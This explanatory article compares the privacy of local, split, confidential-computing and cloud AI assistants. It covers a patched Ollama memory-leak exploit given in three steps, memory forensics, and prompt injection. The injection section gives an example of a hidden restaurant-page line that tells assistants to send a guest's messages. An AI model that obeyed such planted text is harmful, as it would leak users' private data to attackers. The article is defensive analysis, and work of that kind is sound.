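Kost (2025), in *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies*, reports that the security firm UpGuard watched about 400 badly configured llama.cpp servers for a day and found that 117 were leaking what users typed, much of it sexual role-play. UpGuard (2025) called the overall risk low because so few of these servers existed.

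Cyera found a more serious flaw in Ollama, which let an attacker steal its memory with three requests and no password:

1. The attacker uploads a model file that claims to be much larger than it is.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to quantise it. Ollama reads past the end of the file into the neighbouring memory, which can contain other people's prompts, and saves what it finds there as part of the new model.
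3. The attacker tells Ollama to send the new model to the attacker's own server.

Ollama's developers have released a fix. The flaw also shows that prompts left in memory are a risk, because an attacker who can read a server's memory gets old conversations as well as the current one.

The best defence against all of this is to keep the server off the public internet. Its owner can still reach it from a phone through an encrypted private connection, and should set a password and install updates promptly.

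### Deleted chats that an investigator can recover

*Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* presents ORISA, a tool that Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues built at the Georgia Institute of Technology for criminal investigators. It recovers chats that people have deleted from on-device AI apps.

In one demonstration, the team told a small model in an Android app 100 invented facts about a project. They had limited the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, to 256 tokens (about 190 words), so only 14 of the facts still fitted by the end of the chat. The team then deleted the chat and copied the app's memory. ORISA used that copy to rebuild the session with a larger window, and the model could then list 26 of the facts. Across 60 combinations of app, model and window size, the average rose from 27 facts to 46.

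ORISA can recover text that has dropped out of the context window because apps set aside more memory than the window needs. The text stays in that spare memory until something overwrites it, and ORISA recovered 38% of those tokens on average.

The comparison of 26 facts with 14 depends on the tiny context window. All 100 facts came to roughly 1,000 tokens, so a model with an ordinary window would not have lost any of them. More important for privacy, deleting the chat removed nothing from memory. In all 60 cases, ORISA recovered every token that was in the window when the user pressed delete.

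The technique works only if the app is still running and the investigator can copy the phone's memory, which police sometimes do with commercial unlocking tools. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* that the research doesn't show whether anyone could recover chats with cloud assistants in the same way. Closing the app completely after a sensitive chat probably helps, judging by what happened when Ibrahim and colleagues closed llama.cpp.

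ORISA could also produce false evidence. In a separate test, the team asked models 150 questions about things nobody had told them, and the models made up answers 26 times, including a client's passphrase. The rebuilt sessions contained exactly as many such mistakes as the originals, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that investigators can trust them. The matching count shows that ORISA copies a session faithfully. But if a model invents an answer to one in six questions about things its user never mentioned, its replies are poor evidence of what the user said. The recovered text of the user's own prompts is much better.

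### A vault that the operating system can't open

Disk encryption has the same limit at home as in the cloud. It protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't stop ORISA or the Ollama flaw, and a server's disk stays unlocked while the server is running.

In October, Ang and Jiang (2026) announced a stronger defence, Google's AISeal, in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*. An operating system can normally read everything on a phone, so malicious software that takes control of it can too. AISeal puts personal AI data in a protected virtual machine, which works like a separate computer inside the phone. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath Android, stops Android from reading the virtual machine's memory. Google designed AISeal to keep the data unreadable even to an attacker who has taken over Android completely.

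In the full design, an assistant would search and summarise the user's calendar inside the vault, and only the summary would leave. AISeal can currently hold the index of messages and calendar entries, but running the model inside it is a future step for Google. Until then, the model presumably has to read the relevant passages outside the vault, where software like ORISA could find them.

Android also lets users check some of what leaves its older protected area, Private Compute Core, which handles features such as suggested replies. *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone's secure sandbox* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a test version of Android that can record outgoing data for up to three days. The owner can read the log rather than rely only on Google's assurances. The log is another copy of sensitive data, so it is worth deleting afterwards.

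None of these defences controls what the assistant tells other people. If the finished answer is a booking that mentions the sister's pregnancy, the vault will release the booking with that detail included.

### When a web page gives the assistant orders

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the user's request, the stored notes and any web page or email it has to read. It can't reliably tell which parts came from the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if the user had written them.

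Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, who coined the term, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- The agent can read private data.
- It reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It can send information out.

The dinner booking meets all three. The assistant reads the sister's messages, opens the restaurant's web page and writes to the restaurant. Suppose an attacker has hidden a line on the page telling AI assistants that they must send the other guest's last ten messages to confirm the table. If the model follows that instruction, the attacker gets the messages, whether the model runs in a data centre or on a laptop.

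People who build their own assistants by connecting a local model to tools from several sources have no company to fix this kind of hole for them. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found one, including ChatGPT, Slack and several of Google's and Microsoft's assistants. Nearly all the companies fixed it quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data leaked.

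Filters that try to recognise malicious text help less than they seem to. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50.

Removing one of the three conditions is a much safer defence. An assistant that searches old messages but can't go online has nowhere to send them. For errands that require going online, a developer can limit what the assistant can send. Suppose the part that handles the booking can only fill in a form with one of 30 dates, 20 times, 8 party sizes and 6 dietary notes. The form can be filled in 28,800 ways, so an attacker with complete control of it could extract at most log₂ 28,800 ≈ 15 bits per booking, whereas an email could carry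 the whole conversation.

A form is also easier for the user to check before approving it. Approval alone is a weak defence, as the many missed leaks in the group-chat experiment suggest.

### Telling the wrong person

In the earlier example, the assistant told the restaurant about the pregnancy without being attacked. It had the fact in memory and shared it with the wrong recipient. CIMemories, a benchmark that Mireshghallah and colleagues built in 2025 on Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, measures this kind of mistake. It gives a model an invented person's stored details and a task, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels mark which details the task needs and which would be inappropriate to share, such as medical history in a loan application.

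Hannoon and colleagues found that the leading cloud models of the time revealed inappropriate details at rates of up to 69%. Those models are now about a year old, and real users' memories contain fewer traps than the test's. But a local assistant usually has to work with a weaker model.

Fine-tuning a local model could make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that seemingly harmless fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make it worse at keeping private information private. One tuned model mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Someone who trains an adapter on their own messages, or downloads a model tuned by a stranger, may not notice such a change until the assistant reveals something embarrassing.

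Grouping memories under headings helps only a little. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which software checks who the audience is before any memory reaches the model. When the assistant writes to a restaurant, the model would receive only what restaurants may know, so it couldn't reveal other memories. The rules are hard to write, though. A rule that kept all health information from restaurants would protect the sister's privacy but also leave out the user's gluten allergy.

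### What an agent's choices reveal

An assistant can reveal a user's preference without mentioning it. Many systems now store a short profile instead of the user's original words, partly because this seems safer. In one earlier test, summarising cut word-for-word theft of planted secrets by 64% to 76%. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an outsider can often work out the profile anyway.

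UMPeek imitates a colleague or business that deals with the user's agent and has no access to its memory. It sends ordinary requests and examines how the agent makes choices that the request left open. If the agent recommends vegetarian restaurants when nobody mentioned diet, the user may be vegetarian. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then tries a different task, such as arranging catering. It keeps the guess only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it.

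A simple calculation shows how fast this can work. Suppose 10% of users are vegetarian, an agent picks a vegetarian option 95% of the time for them and 30% of the time for everyone else, and its choices are otherwise independent. After *n* vegetarian choices in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(vegetarian) = 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ)

The probability is 26% after one choice, 53% after two, 78% after three and 92% after four.

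By the researchers' measure, UMPeek recovered more than six times as much of the user's profile as the best of seven existing attacks. It also worked on three commercial memory services and on OpenClaw. Defences that altered the agent's answers left much of the profile recoverable. A stricter defence that tracked earlier requests reduced what UMPeek recovered but made the agent less useful. This trade-off is hard to avoid because an agent that follows its user's preferences exactly reveals them to anyone who sees enough of its choices. The same reasoning explains the limits on what a provider can do with noisy reports.

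The attacker needs an agent that keeps answering open-ended requests. A colleague whose requests the agent handles every week could learn much more than a restaurant that receives one booking. Users can reduce the risk by limiting who can send the agent requests and which parts of their profile it uses when answering each person.

### A home agent with a cloud model

OpenClaw usually sends its prompts to a provider's model, so it is self-hosted without being local. For the dinner booking, it would divide the data roughly like this:

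| Data | What stays on the user's machine | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | The original | A full copy with every request |
| Messages | The complete collection and its index | The passages that the search finds |
| Calendar | The complete calendar | The days the agent checks |
| Restaurant's web page | Perhaps a saved copy | The text the agent reads |

The provider never gets the whole inbox at once, but it may receive a good part of it over time. Suppose a user has 100,000 stored passages and makes 20 requests a day, each of which sends ten passages. That comes to 73,000 passages a year. If the search picked them at random, some would go out more than once, and the provider would have seen

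1 − e^(−0.73) ≈ 52%

of the collection by the end of the year. Real searches return to the same passages more often, so the true share would be lower, but the passages that keep coming up are also the most informative about the user.

Once a prompt reaches a provider, the provider's rules apply to it. Hosting an agent at home would not by itself have kept the prompts it sent to OpenAI out of the data that the company had to preserve in 2025.

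This arrangement also combines the risks of both designs, because the provider reads the prompts and the home server can still have an open port or a malicious plugin. The server stores the key to the provider's model, and Cyera lists such keys among the things an attacker could have stolen through the Ollama flaw. A thief could use the key to run up charges on the owner's account.

The user can still read and correct the full record, keep it if the provider changes its terms, and take it to another company's model. To protect the contents as well, they can give the agent access to one calendar and a few conversations rather than a whole account, and use a local model for tasks involving private messages.

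### One company guarding millions of records, or millions of people guarding one each

Storing records at home protects them from bulk demands made to a provider and from changes to the provider's terms. It is less clear whether home storage protects them better from thieves.

Suppose a million people use an assistant. If their provider has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes everybody, the expected number of victims is 10,000 a year. If each person instead keeps their own record and has a 1% chance each year of having it exposed, the expected number is the same. Each user faces the same risk, but the provider's users will probably go decades without a breach and then all be exposed at once.

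As a rough estimate, if Ollama has five million users, which is a guess, the servers that Ibrahim and colleagues found open in July would belong to about 0.7% of them. If thieves emptied all those servers each year, the average user's risk at home would be the same as with a provider that lost everyone's chats once every 150 years. Many open servers contain nothing personal, though, and nobody knows how often providers actually lose chats.

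The average also covers users with very different risks. Someone who keeps their server off the internet and updates it promptly runs a much smaller risk than 0.7%, and someone who leaves it open to the internet runs a much larger one. A provider's customers can do little to reduce their risk from a breach except give the provider less data.

Thieves have more reason to attack a provider than a single home. If a stolen record is worth $5, a million of them in one place are worth $5 million, enough to pay for months of preparation. A single home is worth attacking only if the attack costs almost nothing. But home servers tend to run the same software, so a thief can write one program and use it on many of them. SentinelLABS found the same model format on 48% of the servers it saw.

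Providers can also repair a flaw faster, since they can fix it for all their users at once. If a tenth of the home users who are still vulnerable install a fix each week, 35% remain vulnerable after ten weeks. Warning them is difficult too, because it is often impossible to tell who owns a server. SentinelLABS couldn't even classify the type of network for nearly a fifth of the servers it examined.

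Phones avoid much of this problem. The phone maker can send a fix to every device, as a provider can, while the records stay spread across millions of devices. An on-device assistant also doesn't need to accept connections from the internet. For people who won't look after a server, a phone is therefore the safer of the two local designs. They still have to trust the phone maker, whose updates can change how the assistant uses their records as easily as they can fix a flaw.

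## Can an assistant use powerful cloud models without exposing the user?

A phone is the safer place for most people's records, but it runs the weakest models, and they fall furthest behind on the tasks that need the most personal data. If a large cloud model could do the hard part without its provider learning much about the user, people would have far less reason to accept a weak one. Engineers have tried two main ways to do this. In a split design, the phone can remove personal details from a request before sending it. Confidential computing sends the details to a data centre but tries to stop the people who run it from seeing them.

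### Swapping private details for labels

Suppose the user asks the assistant to email Jonas Weber at the canalside restaurant and book a table on Friday for the user and their sister Clara. A split design could handle this as follows:

1. A small model on the phone marks the private details, which here are two names and an email address.
2. Software replaces them with labels such as PERSON_1, PERSON_2 and EMAIL_1, and keeps the list of replacements on the phone.
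3. The phone sends the cloud model the request with the labels in it.
4. The cloud model writes a polite message to PERSON_1 and returns it.
5. The phone puts the real names back and sends the message.

The provider learns that someone wants a table on Friday. Leaving out the names doesn't make the message any worse, because a polite request to Jonas reads much like one to anyone else.

Now suppose the user copies in the restaurant's menu and asks which dishes are safe for someone with coeliac disease. The phone treats the diagnosis as private and replaces it with HEALTH_1, so the cloud model can't tell which dishes are safe. If the model replies that people with HEALTH_1 should check with the kitchen, the phone puts the diagnosis back in, and the user gets a fluent sentence about coeliac disease with nothing useful about the menu. If the model guesses, the user gets confident advice meant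 for some other illness.

So labels work only when the cloud model can copy a detail from the question into the answer without reasoning about it. The phone could instead send a vaguer description of the detail, but "cannot eat wheat, barley or rye" reveals nearly everything the label hid.

The phone could also request more than it needs. If it requests suitable dishes for each of ten common diets and health conditions, then picks out the right line itself, the provider can't tell which of the ten applies. The answer is about ten times as long, which matters little for one menu. But this works only when the phone can list the possibilities in advance, which it can't do for everything a sister might have written.

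### PAPILLON in 2024

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) tested an early system of this kind on questions people had asked ChatGPT, many of them about job applications, company finances or emails. A local model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote a new prompt that left out the private details instead of using labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered that prompt, and the local model combined the answer with the original question.

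A judge model then decided whether the result was at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer. The team also counted how many of the private details reached the cloud model.

| System | Answers judged good enough | Private details sent to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full question | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone with the full question | 81.5% | None |
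| GPT-4o-mini with the details deleted | 77.2% | None |

Deleting the details and asking the cloud model anyway did worse than not using the cloud at all. PAPILLON beat the local model on its own, but only by four points. It also leaked more than the 7.5% might suggest, because each question contained about three private details. If each detail had an independent 7.5% chance of getting through, then

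1 − 0.925³ ≈ 21%

of the questions would have leaked at least one.

The local model sometimes removed too much. Asked to paraphrase a text message about a customer's clothes, it sent a prompt that described the message without including it. Asked to rewrite an email, it sent a question about cheap transport. Smaller models gave worse answers and leaked more. With a 3-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run comfortably on a phone, only 60.9% of answers were good enough and 24.9% of the private details leaked.

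People agreed with the judge's quality verdicts only 65% to 71% of the time, so the smaller gaps in the table are uncertain. All the models are also long out of date. It is still a problem to rely on a weak model to control what information a strong one receives, and later researchers have mostly dealt with it by training the weak model for that one job.

### A cloud memory full of labels

PAPILLON handled single questions without memory. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces private details with labels in an assistant whose memory is in the cloud. The phone keeps its list of replacements between sessions, so in May it can still match a label the provider stored in March to the right email address.

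MemPrivacy sorts information into four levels. The first covers ordinary tastes and habits, which always go to the cloud unchanged. The second covers details that could identify someone, the third covers details that could do serious harm if leaked, such as medical and financial records, and the fourth covers passwords and other keys that a thief could use immediately. The user chooses the level at which the labels start.

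The team measured how well three existing memory systems answered questions about 40 invented users, with GPT-4.1 as the cloud model. They tested four versions of the data: the original text, text with MemPrivacy's labels, text with labels that didn't indicate the type of detail, and text with the details blanked out.

| Memory system | Original text | MemPrivacy's labels | Labels without a type | Details blanked out |
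|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 38.7% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 67.9% | 63.9% | 26.8% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 37.9% | 33.9% | 21.6% |

MemPrivacy lost at most 1.6 points on either this test or a second one with different data. Labeling a hidden value as an email address evidently helps a memory system store and retrieve it.

The model that spots the details comes in sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so it could fit on a phone. On the team's combined score for finding and classifying private details, the largest version reached 86%, against 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69% for GPT-5.2. The smallest version also beat both. It took under a second on an ordinary message, though the team timed it on a data-centre graphics card and a phone would be slower.

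Chen and colleagues define the privacy risk as the chance that an attacker could recover a detail from what the cloud holds. But they measured only how well the model spots details, and did not attack the stored memories. Their scores imply that the best model missed up to 13% of the details, or nearly a hundred of the 749 that the average test user revealed. The team had packed these conversations with private information, and on more ordinary ones the model missed at most 5%. The questions also tested memory, which suits labels well, whereas the question about the menu would be harder.

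Even with perfect detection, the provider would learn a good deal. People who pay for an assistant have usually given the company their name and card number, so hiding their name in a prompt protects them little. Labels do more for Clara, who has no account and never agreed to anything. The surrounding words can also reveal what a label hides, as in "I can't eat bread because of HEALTH_1". Tastes go to the cloud unprotected, and about a dozen can be enough to single a person out.

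### Blurring details and asking permission

*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) presents SP-Mem, a memory system that blurs many details that MemPrivacy would label. For example, it might store an income as a range, which a model could still use to suggest restaurants the user can afford. The assistant searches only this blurred memory, and the exact values are stored separately. When a task needs exact values, such as a passport number for a form, the system requests the user's permission and fetches only those values.

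The team tested SP-Mem on 5,400 requests from 100 invented users. For requests that needed only the user's preferences, 16% of answers contained an exact private value when the assistant had the user's whole history in its prompt, compared with 0.33% with SP-Mem. When users refused permission, about 1.2% of answers still contained an exact value.

SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the tasks that needed private information. The judge model usually rated SP-Mem's answers at least as good as those from three existing memory systems. Task completion results were closer when SP-Mem was compared with an assistant that had the full history, and they depended on the model.

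SP-Mem mainly controls what an assistant puts in its answers, so it protects users better from the restaurant than from the provider. In the tests, GPT-5.2 read the users' original conversations to build the memory. A developer could move that step and the exact values to the phone, but a much smaller model would then have to do the blurring. An exact value would still go to the cloud model whenever a task needed it and the user agreed. Wang and colleagues counted only exact values as leaks, and warn that blurred details may still identify people.

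A split design can hide the names and the email address in a dinner booking. But the cloud model still has to read what Clara wrote to find the free evening, and a message about being pregnant and tired is revealing even without her name.

### How a request reaches a locked server

Confidential computing leaves the request intact. If the phone's own model can't handle the booking, the phone sends it to the data centre, along with the relevant messages from Clara:

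1. The phone asks the server to prove which software it is running. When the server started, a chip computed a fingerprint of that software, a short code that changes if anybody alters even one character of it. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Engineers call this process attestation.
2. The phone looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
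3. The phone encrypts the request so that only this server can decrypt it. Google Cloud offers app developers software that does this and the checks before it.
4. The server decrypts the request in protected memory, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer.
5. The server erases the request and the answer.

The protected memory works differently on different chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes AMD's version, which Google uses. It splits a server's memory into encrypted segments, and only the virtual machine using a segment can read it. Neither the software that manages the server nor the company that installed that software can read the segments.

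The public log stops an operator from secretly changing the software. If a company wrote a version that copied every request, phones would refuse to connect unless the company added that version to the log, where researchers could inspect it and find the copying.

When all of this works, a thief or a court has very little to take, because the server keeps nothing after it answers.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the new Siri

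Apple's Private Cloud Compute, opened in 2024, runs on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. Apple says the design prevents anyone from singling out one user's requests. Suppose an attacker secretly controls one server out of 10,000, and requests reach servers at random. A user who makes 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year, would on average send less than one a year to the attacker's server. By contrast, a thief who breaks into an ordinary provider's storage could take years of every user's chats.

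The Siri that Apple announced in June 2026 relies heavily on this service. In a demonstration, it planned a party for a World Cup match by finding a mention of coconut cookies in old messages and drafting an invitation that included the recipe. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, reports that Apple refined its top cloud model from Google's Gemini, which it reportedly licenses for about $1 billion a year.

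For its most demanding requests, Apple uses servers in Google's data centres that combine Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and a Google security chip called Titan (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only versions it has approved. In June, Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections and expected to continue through the summer.

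Apple began releasing the new Siri on September 14 (Apple, 2026). At launch, Apple was still sorting out availability in the European Union and China (Holt, 2026, *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*). Early users also had to join a waiting list, which Apple had dropped by November 6 (Chawake, 2026, *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI*). Anyone with a suitable iPhone in most countries can therefore use a confidential cloud assistant without setting anything up, which is much easier than running a home server.

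### Google's version and its planned memory

Google launched a similar service, *Private AI Compute*, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, and Google promises that nobody but the user can access the user's data, "not even Google". According to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*, its first uses were modest and included Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone, and summaries in a voice recording app.

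Servers like these erase everything after each task, so they can't hold an assistant's memory. The memory has to stay on the user's devices, with all the trouble of keeping several copies in step. In September 2026 Google announced a way around this, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*. Google would store each user's memory in encrypted form, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. For each request:

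1. The user's device opens an encrypted connection to the locked server.
2. The server temporarily decrypts the memory in isolated hardware.
3. The model uses the memory to answer, and the server saves anything new.
4. The server encrypts the memory again.

If this works as described, an assistant could remember the gluten allergy on every device while Google holds only a file it can't read. A court could order Google to hand over the file, but not to decrypt it. Google gives the example of someone who sees assembly instructions through smart glasses and later calls them up on a laptop. Both examples are hypothetical, and Google has not yet released a product that works this way.

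Much will depend on what happens when a user loses their only phone. If no other copy of the key exists, the memory is lost. If Google offers a way to recover it, a thief or a government may try to use that method too.

### What outside checks have found

Outsiders have examined parts of both companies' systems.

Auditors report every quarter on how Apple sets up and checks its servers, but Apple says they give no opinion on its AI services. As of July 2026, the latest report Apple listed covered the year to April 30, before Apple announced the move into Google's data centres.

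The security firm NCC Group assessed Google's system between April and September 2025 and found a weakness in the relays that hide where requests come from, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Under certain conditions, someone could use the timing of traffic to work out which user sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once that any one person's traffic is hard to pick out.

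Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a more serious flaw, in the software that prepares Apple's servers, which could have broken the service's privacy guarantees. Apple paid the researcher who found it $150,000. The researcher used tools that Apple provides for finding such flaws, so Apple's openness worked as intended. But the flaw was in software that Apple had published and approved, so a phone's check of a server's fingerprint would have passed. Attestation proves which software a server is running but can't show that the software is free of mistakes.

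### Attacks on the hardware

Locked hardware is hardest to defend against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated this with an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they watched the traffic between processor and memory in servers with Intel's and AMD's protections and recovered secret keys. On Intel's, these included keys used for attestation. This is worse than reading one server's memory, because an attacker with such a key could sign a false fingerprint, and phones would send their requests to a machine with no protection.

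The attack requires physical access, so a stranger on the internet can't carry it out. The people who can are mostly data centre staff, and confidential computing is supposed to protect users from them too. In practice, users still depend on Google to secure its data centres and hire trustworthy staff.

Apple has two defences that should make stolen keys less useful. It keeps a permanent record of every machine in Google's data centres that belongs to the service, so a key from another server shouldn't work. It also requires proof from chips by at least two independent makers for the parts that could leak users' data if someone tampered with them, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

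Side-channel attacks don't need physical access. They infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use, as in the weakness NCC Group found. Apple says it doesn't rely on the chips alone to stop them, but also checks the rest of the software on each machine, including the programs that start the hardware. That is sensible, but it means very many things must be right.

### Depending on the company

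In its own version of the service, Google designs the AI chips, runs the data centres, trains the model and makes the phone, so its promise that even Google can't see the data rests on its own engineering. Apple's expanded service divides the work among Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia. Users depend on more companies as a result, but any one of them would find it harder to cheat unnoticed.

Apple still writes the phone software that checks the servers. It could send out an update that skips the check, and users would probably not notice. On-device assistants share this weakness because they also depend on the phone maker's updates, so an iPhone is unsuitable for either kind of assistant if the user doesn't trust Apple at all.

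Few people can check any of this themselves, so most users have to hope that someone competent is doing it. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Sullivan that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing it "at least facilitates external validation". The discovery of the Sentry flaw suggests that competent people are looking, though a large reward probably encouraged them.

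A company can also change a service after people have come to depend on it. For its first two years, Private Cloud Compute ran entirely on Apple's own servers, which was part of its appeal. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reports that Apple now asks users for permission before it sends their data to Google's machines. Apple was right to ask, but a user who says no loses those features, and no setting restores the service they signed up for. Apple and Google could also withdraw their services or leave a country. Someone with an open-weight model on their own disk can keep using it after any of these changes.

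Locked hardware is also no better than a phone at stopping prompt injection, or an assistant that tells the restaurant too much.

### Calculating with encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because the server would never decrypt the request. In a toy example, a phone that needs to add 3 and 4 hides them by adding the secret numbers 50 and 20, and sends 53 and 24. The server returns their sum, 77, and the phone subtracts 70 to get 7. The numbers the server received don't reveal 3 or 4.

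Multiplication is much harder to do on encrypted numbers, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token. The encrypted numbers are far larger than the originals, and each multiplication adds errors that the software must regularly remove. In *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, Kun (2026) concedes a "nontrivial cost overhead" but writes that it is falling fast. Google's four demonstrations, none of which is a large language model, recommend content, detect card fraud, spot intruders on a network and recognise a spoken trigger word.

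Suppose encryption made a language model only 1,000 times slower, which is a generous assumption. A model that normally writes 60 tokens a second would then take about 17 seconds per token and nearly two hours to write a 400-token answer. To write even one token a second, it could be at most 60 times slower than normal.

Smaller jobs could benefit much sooner. For example, a provider that could rank restaurants using a user's encrypted preferences would not need to add the noise that makes private reports so inaccurate.

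### Comparing the four designs

A developer can combine these methods. A phone could answer easy requests itself, replace names in the harder ones and send those only to locked servers. If a flaw then exposed a server's memory, the attacker would see PERSON_2 instead of Clara's name but could still read whatever she had written.

| Design | Whom the user has to trust | What quality is available |
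|---|---|---|
| Local | The makers of the device and its software, and whoever maintains them | Whatever fits on the hardware, which means a weak model on a phone and a better one on a good computer |
| Split | The same people for the details that the phone hides, and the provider for everything else | Close to the cloud model's when it only has to pass details along, and poor when the answer depends on a hidden detail |
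| Confidential computing | The chipmakers, the company that approves the software, the researchers who check it and the data centre's physical security | A large cloud model's, if the company offers that model on locked servers. Apple and Google use Gemini or models refined from it |
| Ordinary cloud | The provider, its staff and contractors, and its defences against thieves; courts and police can also demand the data | The best models available, as soon as the provider releases them |
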